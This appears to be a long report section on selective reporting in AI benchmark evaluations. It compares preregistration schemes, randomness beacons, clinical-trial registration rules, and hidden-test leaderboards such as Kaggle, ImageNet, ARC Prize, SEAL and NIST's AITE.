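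A private trial helps the developer even if someone else picks the seed, because the developer can use the result to choose its threshold. Once it knows that its model averages about 0.8, it can register a threshold of 0.75 and pass about nine times in ten.

Registration can also come late by accident. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) measured how often training data for language models still contain errors that lawmakers, standards bodies or journals have corrected. Before each step, he wrote down the question, the data, the measures and the results he expected. He then hashed this plan and anchored the hash in the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record that nobody can realistically rewrite.

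For three steps, the Bitcoin block that timestamped the plan came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, so the only evidence that the plans came first is Gracia's own logs. Bitcoin adds a block roughly every ten minutes, so a quick analysis can finish before its plan is timestamped. Waiting for the timestamp before starting the analysis would have avoided this.

Gracia reported the delay himself. He also admits that he made some bets when he already knew part of the result, and says his preregistration establishes "traceability, not bold predictions". His main figure, that 95.5% of the testable errors in one legal dataset remain uncorrected, depends on a search rule he changed after the original failed its check, getting only 24 of 30 cases right. The new rule got 30 of 30 right on a fresh sample, but he didn't timestamp the new rule. Because he published the original plan and a list of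 deviations, readers can see that the rule changed and decide how much to discount the result.

### Registering many plans

A developer can commit to evaluations before running them and still choose which results to publish. Suppose it registers five plans that differ only in the seed, runs all five, and publishes only the highest score. The published plan does predate its run, and its hash and timestamp are genuine. Readers may or may not be able to find the other four plans in a public registry.

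| What the developer does | Entries in a public registry | What readers see |
|---|---|---|
| Registers one plan and runs it once | One | A single planned run |
| Runs five seeds in private, then registers the best | One | A single planned run |
| Registers five plans under its own name and publishes one result | Five | A score that may be the best of five |
| Registers five plans under five names and publishes one result | One under each name | A single planned run |

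Readers can find the extra plans by counting entries only if the registry lists every entry, the developer can't switch names, and readers can tell which plans concern the same test. If so, they can correct the published 87 for being the best of five. Counting entries can never reveal the private trials, because the developer registered nothing until they were over.

PRML's registry only partly meets these conditions. By default it publishes the whole file, so anyone could look for several plans with the same test set and producer. But it doesn't require an account, so a developer could apparently enter a different name each time. With the sealed option, it publishes only the hash and timestamps, so readers have nothing to group the entries by. Öztürk states that the format doesn't require anyone to publish every claim they register and calls selective publication "a conduct question". His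 ideas for a later version include resistance to selective disclosure, apparently by recording how many plans belong to one batch.

nocherry's *Commit-Reveal Service Specification*, a draft design for a commitment service, builds the count into the receipt. Each user signs commitments with a key, and the server adds a signed statement of how many commitments that key has made in the past hour and the past month. In the draft's example, these are 3 and 47. The server never refuses a commitment, and readers decide for themselves whether the numbers look suspicious.

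This would catch a careless developer but not a determined one. Anybody can make a new key in a moment, and because the servers don't share records, a developer could send each plan to a different server and have a count of one at each. By default the servers also delete their data after a month, although users' receipts remain valid. To keep a reliable count, a registry would have to check who its users are and keep its entries permanently.

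### Waiting for the next model

Preregistration works best when the data don't exist yet. Language models weaken it because researchers can try out prompts on a released model before they register one. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes registering a test to run on a model that hasn't been released yet.

The proposed protocol is meant for researchers who use language models as instruments, for instance to sort thousands of texts into categories. Such researchers can p-hack, which means trying one analysis after another until a statistical test supports the conclusion they want. Under the protocol, a researcher tries prompts on current models for as long as she likes. She then registers the data, prompt, settings and statistical tests, together with a rule for which future models qualify, and runs the study on the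 first qualifying model to come out. The rule must be precise enough for a third party to decide whether a new release qualifies.

Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, a model labels 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a human or by AI. Humans presumably wrote all of them, since they predate widely available chatbots, so the researchers counted a false effect if the model labeled at least 3% as AI. In the other, a model compares 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picks the day with fewer calories. The model should pick the second day about half the time, so picking it at least 53% of the time counted as a false effect.

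They gave both tasks to 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, in 11 configurations. Some changed the wording, for example by describing the diet programme as promising. Others changed the temperature or put ten items into one request. Whenever a configuration produced a false effect on one model, they checked whether it did so again on the next model released.

| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
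|---|---|---|
| False effects | 23 | 44 |
| Absent on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| 95% interval for that share | 53.5% to 87.5% | 58.2% to 83.7% |

They also followed their own protocol. They registered the plan on 25 March 2026, and on 31 March xAI released Grok 4.20, the first model that qualified. Seven configurations had produced false effects on the previous model, GPT 5.4, and six of them did not on Grok 4.20. GPT 5.4 had come out shortly before the registration and was not on the registered list of pilot models, but leaving it out would not weaken the result, because all five false effects on the model before it, GPT 5.3, were also absent on Grok 4.20.

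About one in four false effects still carried over to the next model. On the food diaries, the carry-over rate was 27%, but 24% of all usable combinations of model and configuration in the published results (44 of 184) gave a false effect. A configuration chosen for misleading one model was therefore hardly more likely than any other to mislead the next. On the peer reviews, the carry-over rate was 26% and the overall rate was 12%, so some prompts do seem to mislead one model after another. The protocol removes most of what a researcher gains by searching, but it can't make the underlying method more accurate. Most of the false effects were also small. To pass a conventional significance test on 100 diaries, the second day would have to win 59% of the time, and only two of the 44 reached that.

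The protocol still removes at least 60% of false effects when someone tries to get around it by registering the configuration with the strongest effect on the latest model, or the one that has misled the most models so far. It removes at least half when they use only one company's models, although these samples are small. To check that real effects survive, the researchers resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower in 55% to 95% of pairs. The next model found these effects about as often as a repeat on the same model did. The protocol does require waiting for the next model, with a median wait of about ten days for someone who registers on a random date.

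Waiting for a new model without registering a plan would not help. Four of the six models released after the registration gave a false effect in at least one configuration, so a researcher who could search the configurations freely would still find one. Registering many plans is also a problem. Someone who had registered all 11 food-diary configurations before Grok 4.20 came out would have had three false effects to choose from. Thomas and colleagues reply that registries for scientific studies already limit this. AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans, and the Open Science Framework makes every plan public after an embargo.

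The protocol suits researchers who don't control the models. A developer can run its next model for months before release, so a release date doesn't stop it from trying prompts first. It also decides when to release the model and which checkpoint to release. Testing whichever model comes next is better suited to claims about the world or about models in general, but a developer usually wants to measure one particular model. It could register a test before training begins, but it could then train the model to do well on that test.

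### Drawing the seed after the commitment

A developer can commit to using a random number that doesn't exist yet, which is easier than committing to a model it hasn't seen. A randomness beacon is a public service that publishes a signed random number at fixed intervals. The nocherry draft supports two beacons: drand, which publishes a number every three seconds, and one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes a number every minute.

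For an evaluation, the method could work as follows:

1. The developer commits to a plan that names the beacon and leaves the seed open.
2. The first beacon number published after the commitment determines the seed. A fixed formula combines the number with the hash of the plan.
3. The developer runs the test with that seed and publishes the plan and the answers.
4. A reader looks up the beacon number, calculates the seed and checks that the developer used it.

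The developer's five private runs no longer help it find a lucky seed, because it can't know which seed it will get. A beacon can also help show that the run came after the plan, which a timestamp can't. If somebody re-runs the test with the beacon's seed and gets exactly the same answers, the original run must have happened after the beacon published that number. This check requires software that reproduces results exactly and a reader with access to the model.

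The nocherry draft uses a beacon to choose test items. For example, a benchmark's creator may want to prove that its 500 questions are good without revealing all of them. The creator commits to the hash of every question and asks for 10% to be opened. The service shuffles the list using the next beacon number and takes the first 50. Anyone can repeat the shuffle, so the creator can't reveal only the best 50. For short lists, the service combines the beacon number, the commitment and the item's hash into a number between 0 and 2⁶⁴, and selects the item if the result is below 10% of 2⁶⁴.

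The same method could draw 100 questions from a pool of 5,000 for each evaluation, but the score would then usually vary more with the draw than it does with the seed. Developers comparing scores could reduce this variation by agreeing to use one beacon number, and therefore the same questions. A developer with the whole pool could still run all 5,000 questions in advance and publish the answers to whichever 100 the beacon chose.

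The beacon determines only the choices that the plan assigns to it. The developer can still tune the prompt and the harness in private, and it can commit again if it doesn't like the draw. With drand it could get 20 new seeds a minute by changing a comma in the plan each time, so readers again need a reliable count of commitments. If the software doesn't reproduce results exactly, the developer could repeat the run with the official seed and keep the best score. Nobody can make it publish a result it dislikes. The nocherry draft describes revealing the selected items as an expectation that the service can't enforce.

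Committing to several runs and publishing their average is a cheaper protection against lucky seeds. If single runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of 20 runs has a standard deviation of only about 0.45, so picking the luckiest average would raise the score only slightly.

### Protocols and how few people follow them

*PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, covers the whole evaluation rather than the hash. It has six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and review. Evaluators submit the plan to a time-stamped repository at the end of the third phase. They run pilot tests in the fourth phase and document any resulting changes. At the end, they complete the registration with a final report that explains every deviation from the plan.

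Thomas and colleagues put the pilot before registration, which makes sense when the final test uses an unreleased model, because a pilot on current models reveals little about the result. PREP-Eval puts the pilot after registration, as it should when the evaluator already has the model, since a pilot may then reveal the result. PREP-Eval relies on evaluators to keep to this order, because the repository doesn't show whether they ran a pilot before registering.

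The protocol also lets evaluators revise their goals, which Carro and colleagues consider normal in a complex project. They want the revisions recorded so that readers can see how the results influenced the changes. They think the protocol is particularly useful for small and medium-sized teams without established procedures, and they illustrate it with six examples, from a customer service agent to a choice between two face recognition systems. These teams probably benefit most from having to plan properly. A large developer with a strong interest in a good score is a harder case, because PREP-Eval can't detect plans or runs that the developer leaves out.

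In January 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published NIST AI 800-2, an initial public draft of guidance on benchmark tests. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST took comments until 31 March and asked, among other things, which practices were established and which were still emerging. Öztürk points out that the draft compares writing down criteria in advance to scientific preregistration. Developers are not required to follow the guidance.

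There is little sign that developers preregister their evaluations. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a government programme, asks participants in writing to publish the thresholds they use to interpret their results. Öztürk read all 29 of its published case studies and reports in *falsify* that only three let readers work out what separated a good result from a bad one. He has an interest in finding such gaps, but he published his reading of each case so that others can dispute it.

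He also points out that none of the 635 benchmarks catalogued by Reuel and colleagues has anything in the preregistration field. But Reuel and colleagues filled in their records from published documents and left it to separate registration systems to record commitments made before a run, so an empty field doesn't show that the evaluators made no plan.

PRML has had few users. In May 2026 Öztürk registered a prediction that the project would attract at least three outside contributors within 14 days, and it attracted none. Around the same time he found that a bug had made his registry count eight producers instead of two. In October he registered six thresholds for a test of SynthID-Text, a watermark for AI-generated text. The watermark met the thresholds in 8 of 12 cases, and he published all the outputs, including those for the four failures.

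He also plans to stop developing the format and only maintain it if nobody requires a PRML receipt or pays for work that uses it by 1 February 2027. He had originally chosen 1 December 2026 and a different criterion, and he publicly announced the change as a correction.

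## What happened when medicine required trials to be registered?

Few AI developers register their evaluations in advance, and nobody requires them to. Medical researchers were in a similar position until 2005. They could enter a clinical trial, a study that compares treatments by giving them to different groups of patients, in a public registry before it began, but most did not. In 2005 the leading medical journals made registration a condition of publication, and the US Congress later required it by law for many trials.

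### The journals' condition

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced in September 2004 that its 11 member journals would consider a trial for publication only if the researchers had registered it publicly by the time the first patient enrolled. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling patients from 1 July 2005. Researchers had until 13 September 2005 to register trials that had started enrolling earlier.

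The rule makes researchers decide whether to register a trial before they know its result. If they don't register it, they can't publish it later in journals that require registration, however well the treatment works. Once they register, the entry stays public even if the treatment fails. Browsers put similar pressure on certificate authorities by refusing unlogged certificates, but journals can't pressure a company that doesn't want to publish.

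The editors' second statement, *Update on Trials Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005), listed 20 required fields. These included the treatment, the planned number of patients, whether an ethics committee had approved the trial, and the primary outcome, which is the main result the trial is designed to measure, such as deaths within a year. Some companies were already making uninformative entries, such as "investigational drug" for the name of the drug, and the editors said they would treat these as inadequate. They exempted phase 1 trials, the early tests of a drug's toxicity and of how the body handles it, much as an evaluation log might exempt development runs.

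### The law on results

Readers can learn from a registry that a trial exists, but the journals' rule didn't oblige anyone to publish the result. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 requires the sponsor, the organisation in charge of a trial, to post results on the government's registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of the last patient's final measurement for the primary outcome. The Act also gives sponsors up to 21 days after the first patient's enrolment to register the trial, so a sponsor can obey the law and still break the journals' rule.

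The law covers only some trials of drugs and medical devices. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* (2025) reports that most of the more than 500,000 studies on the registry in July 2024 were not covered by it. Lawyers and researchers disagreed for years about which trials the law covered, until a regulation that took effect in 2017 settled the question. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the US, can fine a sponsor $10,000 or more for each day a trial's results are overdue.

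Sponsors must also keep their entries accurate. If an out-of-date entry makes a trial look overdue, the sponsor has broken the law even if the trial is still running.

### Heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) provides the best-known evidence that registration changed published results. Kaplan and Irvin searched grant records for every large trial of a drug or dietary supplement for heart disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had funded between 1970 and 2012. Using grant records meant they could also find unpublished trials. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. None of the earlier trials was on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and all of the later ones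 were.

A researcher who hasn't named a primary outcome in advance can measure several outcomes and emphasize the most favorable one. Under the usual statistical test, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit on any one outcome. With ten independent outcomes, the chance of at least one false benefit would be 22%. Outcomes in real trials are correlated, so the chance would be somewhat lower. Seven of the 30 earlier papers did not identify a primary outcome.

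The study can't show that registration caused the change, because all the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were. Anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the difference. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge two other possible causes. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and the institute had become directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. They found little support for the idea that later trials used tougher comparisons, since about 60% used a placebo in both periods.

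Another problem is that twelve of the 25 later trials in the data had received funding by 1996, before the 1997 law that created ClinicalTrials.gov, so researchers probably registered many of them after enrolling patients. Late registration matters less for a large trial than for an AI evaluation, because such a trial can run for years before anyone sees the results.

Twelve of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health, a finding that doesn't depend on comparing the two periods. Almost half of the later trials could therefore have claimed success if the researchers had been free to choose the outcome afterwards, close to the 57% success rate before 2000.

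### Outcomes that changed after registration

Naming an outcome in a registry doesn't stop researchers from reporting a different one. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015, comparing each paper with the plan as it stood before the trial began. If researchers had since edited their registry entry, the team used the earlier version from the registry's archive. The archive serves a similar purpose to a consistency proof, but readers have to trust the registry's operator to keep it honestly.

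In 58 of the 67 trials, the paper contained undisclosed changes from the plan. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and they added 365 undisclosed new outcomes. The standard was strict, since a single undisclosed change to a minor outcome counted, but 13 trials left out at least one primary outcome entirely. The team did not judge the reasons for the changes or whether they made the treatments look better.

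The researchers wrote to five journals about 58 trials whose papers broke a reporting standard that all five journals had endorsed. The journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received, while *The Lancet* published most of its letters after an average delay of 150 days. Checking a trial took between one and seven hours, so the journals could have checked each one before publication.

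Recent studies of particular fields have found similar problems. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* (2024) found that 76 of 285 trials of digestive and liver disease had primary outcomes that differed in a major way from the registered ones. The most common difference was the time of measurement, and 13 trials had promoted a secondary outcome to primary. *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials* (2024) found that 124 of 466 publications had primary outcomes that did not match the registered ones at all. Only four publications gave specific reasons for a mismatch.

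### Results that never appeared

The 2007 law let outsiders count missing results. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre downloaded the whole registry in September 2019 for *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020) and identified 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported 1,722 (41%) on time, 964 late and 1,523 not at all. The researchers estimated that the FDA could have collected more than $4 billion in fines by then, but found no record that it had collected any.

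Companies were more likely than universities to report on time, and the US government's own trials did worst, with 31% reported on time. DeVito and colleagues set up a public website, updated daily, that lists every overdue trial and its sponsor.

In April 2026 the FDA announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered by the law had no results on the registry. On 30 March it had written to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, asking them to comply voluntarily. In 2019, 36% of the trials whose results were due had none, but the two analyses may not have counted the same kinds of trial, so it isn't certain that reporting has improved.

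The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. In *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, a post on an FDA law blog, Wicks and Clissold (2026) reply that in their experience most sponsors miss the reporting deadline because they are disorganised, for example when staff leave or nobody knows whose job it is. The government's own poor reporting record supports this explanation, because its agencies have less to gain from hiding a failed drug. Wicks and Clissold also count 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and only eight formal notices since 2021. Sponsors who ignored the law have therefore faced little risk, whatever their reason.

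### Late entries and missing ones

Many researchers register their trials after they have begun. Harriman and Patel (2016), in *When are clinical trials registered?*, examined 108 trials that one family of journals published in 2013 and found that only 33 had been registered before the first patient enrolled. Later samples show more timely registration. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (2025) reports that 64% of trials completed between 2014 and 2017 were registered before enrollment began. According to *Retrieval-enhanced drafting of ClinicalTrials.gov data elements from clinical protocols* (2026), up to 16–18% of trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health were registered late between 2019 and 2022. The samples cover different groups of trials, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of the trend.

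Some trials are registered too late for registration to serve its purpose. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration* (2018) found that 99 of 439 registered trials had been registered at least 30 days late. In 67 of those, the researchers could have seen some data on the primary outcome before registering. Only one of the 99 papers disclosed the late registration.

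Rejecting a trial for late or missing registration often doesn't keep it out of print. Blanco, Loder and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ*, followed 176 trials submitted between 2019 and 2021 that had not met the editors' registration rule. Most had registered late, with a median delay of 193 days, and 23 had not registered at all. Journals published 155 of the 176, and 96 of those appeared in journals that claimed to follow the rule. Only 24 of the published papers disclosed the problem. The study included only trials that editors had flagged, so it can't show how common late registration is.

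For later submissions, *The BMJ* asked authors whether they had registered their trials in advance. Of 72 authors who had registered late and answered the question, 60 said yes. Some may have misunderstood the question or believed that ethics committee approval was enough. Blanco and colleagues took each trial's start date from the submitted paper instead of the registry, because earlier researchers had found that some authors change the registered date to make a late registration look on time. For the same reason, an evaluation log should not rely on a start time that the developer enters.

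Trials that were never entered in a registry can't be found by searching it, so *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials* (2025) used the separate records of ethics committees, which must approve a trial before it begins. Of 347 trials that committees in the UK, Switzerland, Germany and Canada approved in 2016, 5.8%, or about 20, were missing from the registries, and 20.5% had no results available.

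### Why a run is easier to hide than a trial

A company would have to involve many outsiders to run a secret clinical trial, but an AI developer can run an evaluation with one employee. If the evaluation takes an hour, the employee can repeat it several times in an afternoon.

| What makes a trial hard to hide | Closest counterpart for an evaluation run |
|---|---|
| Patients have to agree to take part | Usually none, unless the test uses people, as Chatbot Arena does |
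| An ethics committee has to approve the trial first | None for most tests |
| Doctors and hospitals receive the drug and keep records | Computing time, which the developer or its cloud provider records |
| A regulator has to approve the product before sale | None for language models in the US |
| A repeat can take years and millions of dollars | A repeat may take an hour |

Patients and ethics committees are the hardest part of the medical system to replace in AI evaluation, because they know about a trial before anyone has results. Singh and colleagues could find Meta's private variants on Chatbot Arena because the public takes part in that test, but Meta could run a private benchmark on its own computers without involving anyone outside the company.

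Drug regulators also have power over sponsors that nobody has over an AI developer. A company usually needs the FDA's permission to test an unapproved drug on people, and must get its approval to sell the drug. Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals heightened enforcement focus on ClinicalTrials.gov compliance* (2026) notes that sponsors must certify with certain marketing applications that they complied with the registry's rules. An evaluation's computing time leaves records, as a supply of drugs does, but the developer often holds the computing records itself, and a short test is hard to pick out among thousands of other jobs.

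Medicine's registration rules permit delays that would be too long for AI evaluation. US law allows 21 days for registering a trial, which is short compared with a study that lasts years, but in that time a developer could complete 504 one-hour runs in a row, and far more in parallel. Trials are also too expensive to repeat until one comes out well by luck, so most selection happens in the choice of outcomes or in leaving whole trials unpublished. Copying the medical rules would deal with those problems in AI evaluation, but a developer could still run a test twenty times before registering it.

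Medicine's experience suggests that a registry exposes missing results only when people are forced to enter a study before it starts and somebody checks afterwards. DeVito and colleagues could name the sponsors of 1,523 unreported trials because both had happened. Ethics committees had approved other trials that nobody registered, so readers of the registry did not know they existed. In the COMPare trials, the plans were public, but the journals had not compared them with the papers.

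An evaluation log would have an advantage over a trial registry because software could fill it in. If Wicks and Clissold are right that most sponsors who fail to report do so because they are disorganised, a harness that logged every run when it started and again when it finished would prevent most failures of that kind. A developer could still hide runs by using a copy of the harness with the logging switched off.

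## What if every run has to go through the benchmark's owner?

A developer can hide runs by switching off a harness's logging only if it also has the questions and can grade the answers. Some benchmark owners keep the questions, the correct answers, or both private, so a developer has to go to them for every score, and they can count the requests.

### Who has the questions

Keeping that test set secret meets the first of the four conditions for closing the selective-reporting gap, which is that a run outside the log is impossible or worthless, because a developer can't make 20 private runs of a test it doesn't have. The owner can also record each attempt before releasing a score and tell unfinished attempts from finished ones. Whether it can recognise all of one developer's attempts depends on how carefully it checks the identity of whoever requests a run.

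The protection depends on what the developer gets to see. It is strongest when the owner runs the model on its own computers, because the developer sees neither the questions nor the answers. More often, the owner sends the questions to the developer's online service and marks the replies, so every question passes through the developer's servers. In competitions, the owner often publishes the questions and keeps only the answers secret. The developer can then run its model as often as it likes but has to ask the owner for each score, unless it works out the answers itself, for instance by paying people to label the test images.

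### Two entries for the final score

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, splits the hidden answers into two parts. During a competition, it scores each submission on the first part and ranks the teams by their best result. It uses the second part only after the competition closes. According to a handbook from the publisher Packt, each competitor chooses a few submissions for this final scoring, usually two, before seeing any score on the second part. A team that has submitted 200 times therefore gets two chances at the final score. If the better of the two counts, luck adds about half a standard deviation, compared with nearly three for the best of 200.

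Competitions also limit attempts while they are running. DrivenData's *Code submission format* allows each participant one account and a fixed number of submissions, and the company disqualifies anyone who tries to get around the limit.

In its 2025 competition, ARC Prize began requiring entrants to share their solutions before they saw their final scores, which came from a private set of puzzles that few people can access. It kept the rule for 2026. The rule stops entrants from keeping a method secret after seeing a poor final score.

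### The Ladder

Contestants who can't see a test's answers can still learn about them from their scores. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a contestant repeatedly submits random answers. One submission might get 512 right and the next 489. She keeps the first and reverses every answer in the second, which makes 511 right. Once she has many lists that are slightly better than chance, she answers each question by majority vote among them. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) simulated this and raised the score from 50% to 80% within a thousand submissions. The contestant would still score 50% on new questions, because she has learned nothing about the subject.

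Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed announcing a new score only if it clearly beats the old one. They wrote their algorithm for error rates, where lower is better. For scores, it works like this:

1. Choose a margin η, such as 1 point, and set the announced score R to minus infinity.
2. When a submission arrives, calculate its score h on the hidden answers.
3. If h is greater than R + η, round h to the nearest multiple of η and make that the new R. Otherwise leave R as it is.
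4. Announce R, whether or not it has changed, and wait for the next submission.

With a margin of 1 point, a contestant who scores 78, 81, 76, 87 and 80 sees 78, 81, 81, 87 and 87. She learns that her third and fifth attempts were not improvements, but she doesn't learn their scores. The majority-vote attack relies on many small clues, and under the Ladder a contestant gets one only when she sets a new record. Each record makes the next harder to set, so a contestant who guesses at random sets few.

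Blum and Hardt define the leaderboard's error as the largest gap, at any point in the competition, between the announced score and the true score of the best submission so far. The true score is what that submission would get on an endless supply of similar questions. With n hidden questions, k submissions and a well-chosen margin, they prove that the error is very likely to be at most a constant times

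(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

On a leaderboard that announces every score, the majority-vote attack produces an error that grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test questions. On a 1,000-question test, going from 10 submissions to 1,000 increases that error about tenfold, while the Ladder's error bound grows by about 15%.

The guarantee is weak for small tests. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Zheng calculates that 10-point precision needs 1,000 questions and 1-point precision needs a million. By the same rule, a set of 120 puzzles supports a precision of only about 20 points. This is a worst case, and the Ladder did much better in Blum and Hardt's own simulated attack on 4,000 hidden answers, where its error was no larger than chance alone would produce. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality and got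 nearly the same ranking as Kaggle. The replay shows that the Ladder does little harm to honest contestants, but not how much it helps, because that competition had little overfitting.

The Ladder also can't remove luck. In the example, it reported the lucky 87. Blum and Hardt prove that no scoring method can guarantee an error smaller than a constant times √(log(k)/n), so a reader still needs to know k, the number of submissions.

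### Thirty accounts on ImageNet

In its simplest form, the Ladder keeps one announced score for each team, which works only if each team has one account. Zheng extended the bound to a contestant with M accounts, for whom it is a constant times (M log(k) / n)^(1/3). Thirty accounts would make it about three times as large. A contestant who opened a new account for every submission would see every score, and the Ladder would offer no protection.

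A few months after Blum and Hardt published the Ladder, the organisers of ImageNet, a leading AI competition, found that one team was using many accounts. Researchers competed each year to build the program that best recognised pictures from a large labelled collection. The organisers kept the answers to the test pictures and ran a server that scored submissions, with a limit of two a week. According to ImageNet (2015), a team from the Chinese internet company Baidu used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, when one account could have made about 48 submissions. In March the team submitted more than 40 times in five days.

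The server recorded all these submissions, but under the wrong names. The 200 submissions came from 30 accounts and averaged about seven each, far below the limit. The organisers had met the condition that every run is recorded, but not the condition that readers can tell which developer made each entry.

The organisers noticed the pattern on 14 May, and ImageNet published a first notice five days later without naming the team. They explained that the team could have gained by picking the best of many similar solutions, for "a small but potentially significant advantage", and by using the test data to decide which methods to develop further. They told the team that its results were not directly comparable with other people's and asked it to stay out of the competition for 12 months. The team called exceeding the limit a mistake and apologised. AIwire (2015) reports that Baidu held its own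 inquiry and dismissed the team's leader, Ren Wu, who denied breaking any rules.

Anyone could open an ImageNet account, but organisations that keep private tests for language models generally deal with a few large companies under contract, so they can check identity more easily.

### Private tests for language models

Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, launched its SEAL leaderboards in May 2024 with unpublished questions on coding, mathematics and other subjects. According to *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024), a model can by default appear on a leaderboard only if none of its developer's models has been given the questions before, because the developer could have saved them from an earlier test. For major launches, Scale may make an exception and show the model in grey with a warning.

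Scale still states the rule, but how it works in practice is unclear. In October 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, Muse Wonder 1.0 and Muse Spark 1.1 held the top three places on Scale Labs' finance leaderboard. Scale may have tested them all at once, replaced the questions or made exceptions. Its leaderboards also mix private and open datasets, and the rule matters less for questions that anyone can download.

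ARC Prize uses its semi-private set, the source of the twelve GPT-6 Astra scores, to test commercial models through their makers' services. Its policy is to make a single run rather than average several. A single run is noisier than an average, but nobody has chosen it for its score. ARC Prize also tells developers not to use its tests as a tool for improving their models, and explains why whenever it leaves out a reasoning level. It publishes results within 30 days of finishing the test, or of the model's release if it tested the model beforehand, and sponsors can't delay publication. The policy doesn't require it to publish results for models that are never released, so if ARC Prize tested five private versions of a model and the developer released one, it would have to publish only that one's results.

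NIST, which runs one of the public randomness beacons, began its own programme, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), in the summer of 2026. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST tests them on data that it withholds from the developers. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three initial tests, in all of which models interpret images: 641 items on controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures that trap single electrons), 10,000 on genetic variants and 3,000 on public safety events. NIST has long done this kind of testing for face recognition, and Truong, Wang and colleagues consider those evaluations the gold standard in that field (*Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*).

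NIST promises to post the results of all submitted systems with the names of the organisations behind them, a commitment no other scheme here makes. In its road map, however, NIST (2026) promises results for "each eligible model" and does not define "eligible". It is too early to tell which version NIST will follow, since the programme launched with results from a single model.

| Scheme | Limit on attempts | Is the number of attempts public? | Are all scores public? |
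|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle competitions | A limited rate during the competition, and usually two final entries | Yes, the leaderboard lists each team's number of entries | No, it ranks each team by its best |
| Scale AI's SEAL | The first test only, with exceptions | No | Scale doesn't promise this |
| ARC Prize's semi-private set | A single run for each score | No | For released models, apart from reasoning levels that ARC Prize omits with an explanation |
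| NIST's AITE | None in its overview | Readers could count them if NIST posts every submission | Yes in the overview, "eligible" models only in the road map |

### What the owner can't count

A developer can practise on similar questions without the owner's knowledge. ARC Prize publishes hundreds of puzzles for practice, and a developer could try 20 prompts on them and take the best one to the official test. This is not selective reporting. If the official questions are new, luck on the practice questions doesn't carry over, and a single official run gives a fair score for the chosen prompt. But the score may still overstate how well the model does on other kinds of problem.

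A more serious weakness is that the questions pass through the developer's own service. After one official test, a developer that had kept the questions could work out the answers and run the test as often as it liked. When the owner tested the developer's next model, it would count one attempt, although the developer might have made 20 in private. ARC Prize requires developers to agree not to keep any data from its tests, but acknowledges that some questions could leak over time. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the same warning about the 120 semi-private puzzles of an earlier version. ARC Prize therefore releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year. It also watches the gap between scores on public and semi-private puzzles, because a narrowing gap can mean that models have seen the semi-private ones. A test on secure hardware that hid the questions from the developer and the model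 from the owner would avoid the problem.

The owner may also have reasons to favour a developer. Truong and colleagues point out that Scale sells training data to the companies whose models it ranks, so the data it sells could resemble its tests and raise its clients' scores. Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale in 2025, and its Muse models held the first three places on Scale's test of crisis support in October 2026. This doesn't show that Scale favours Meta, and other companies' models lead many of Scale's leaderboards, but readers have to trust that Scale is neutral. ARC Prize also accepts money and computing credits from AI developers, but it discloses its donors, gives them no special access to the puzzles, and bars staff with a personal interest in a developer from decisions about testing it.

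An owner can also choose among its own runs. On one of its benchmarks, which is based on a game, Epoch AI used to test each model at two settings for when the model condenses its notes, and reported the better result. It now uses one setting for nearly all models, but has kept the better result for runs from before about September 2026. If results at the two settings differed only by luck, older models would have an advantage of about half a standard deviation over newer ones. Readers can allow for this because Epoch AI discloses it.

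Many evaluations have no outside owner. SWE-bench Verified's questions are public, so any developer can run the whole test in private. Developers also write their own tests, including many safety tests, and hold the questions, the answers and the model. Handing such a test to an outside organisation would not help much, because the developer has already seen the questions. The organisation would have to write new ones and keep them secret.

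### Logging the owner's count

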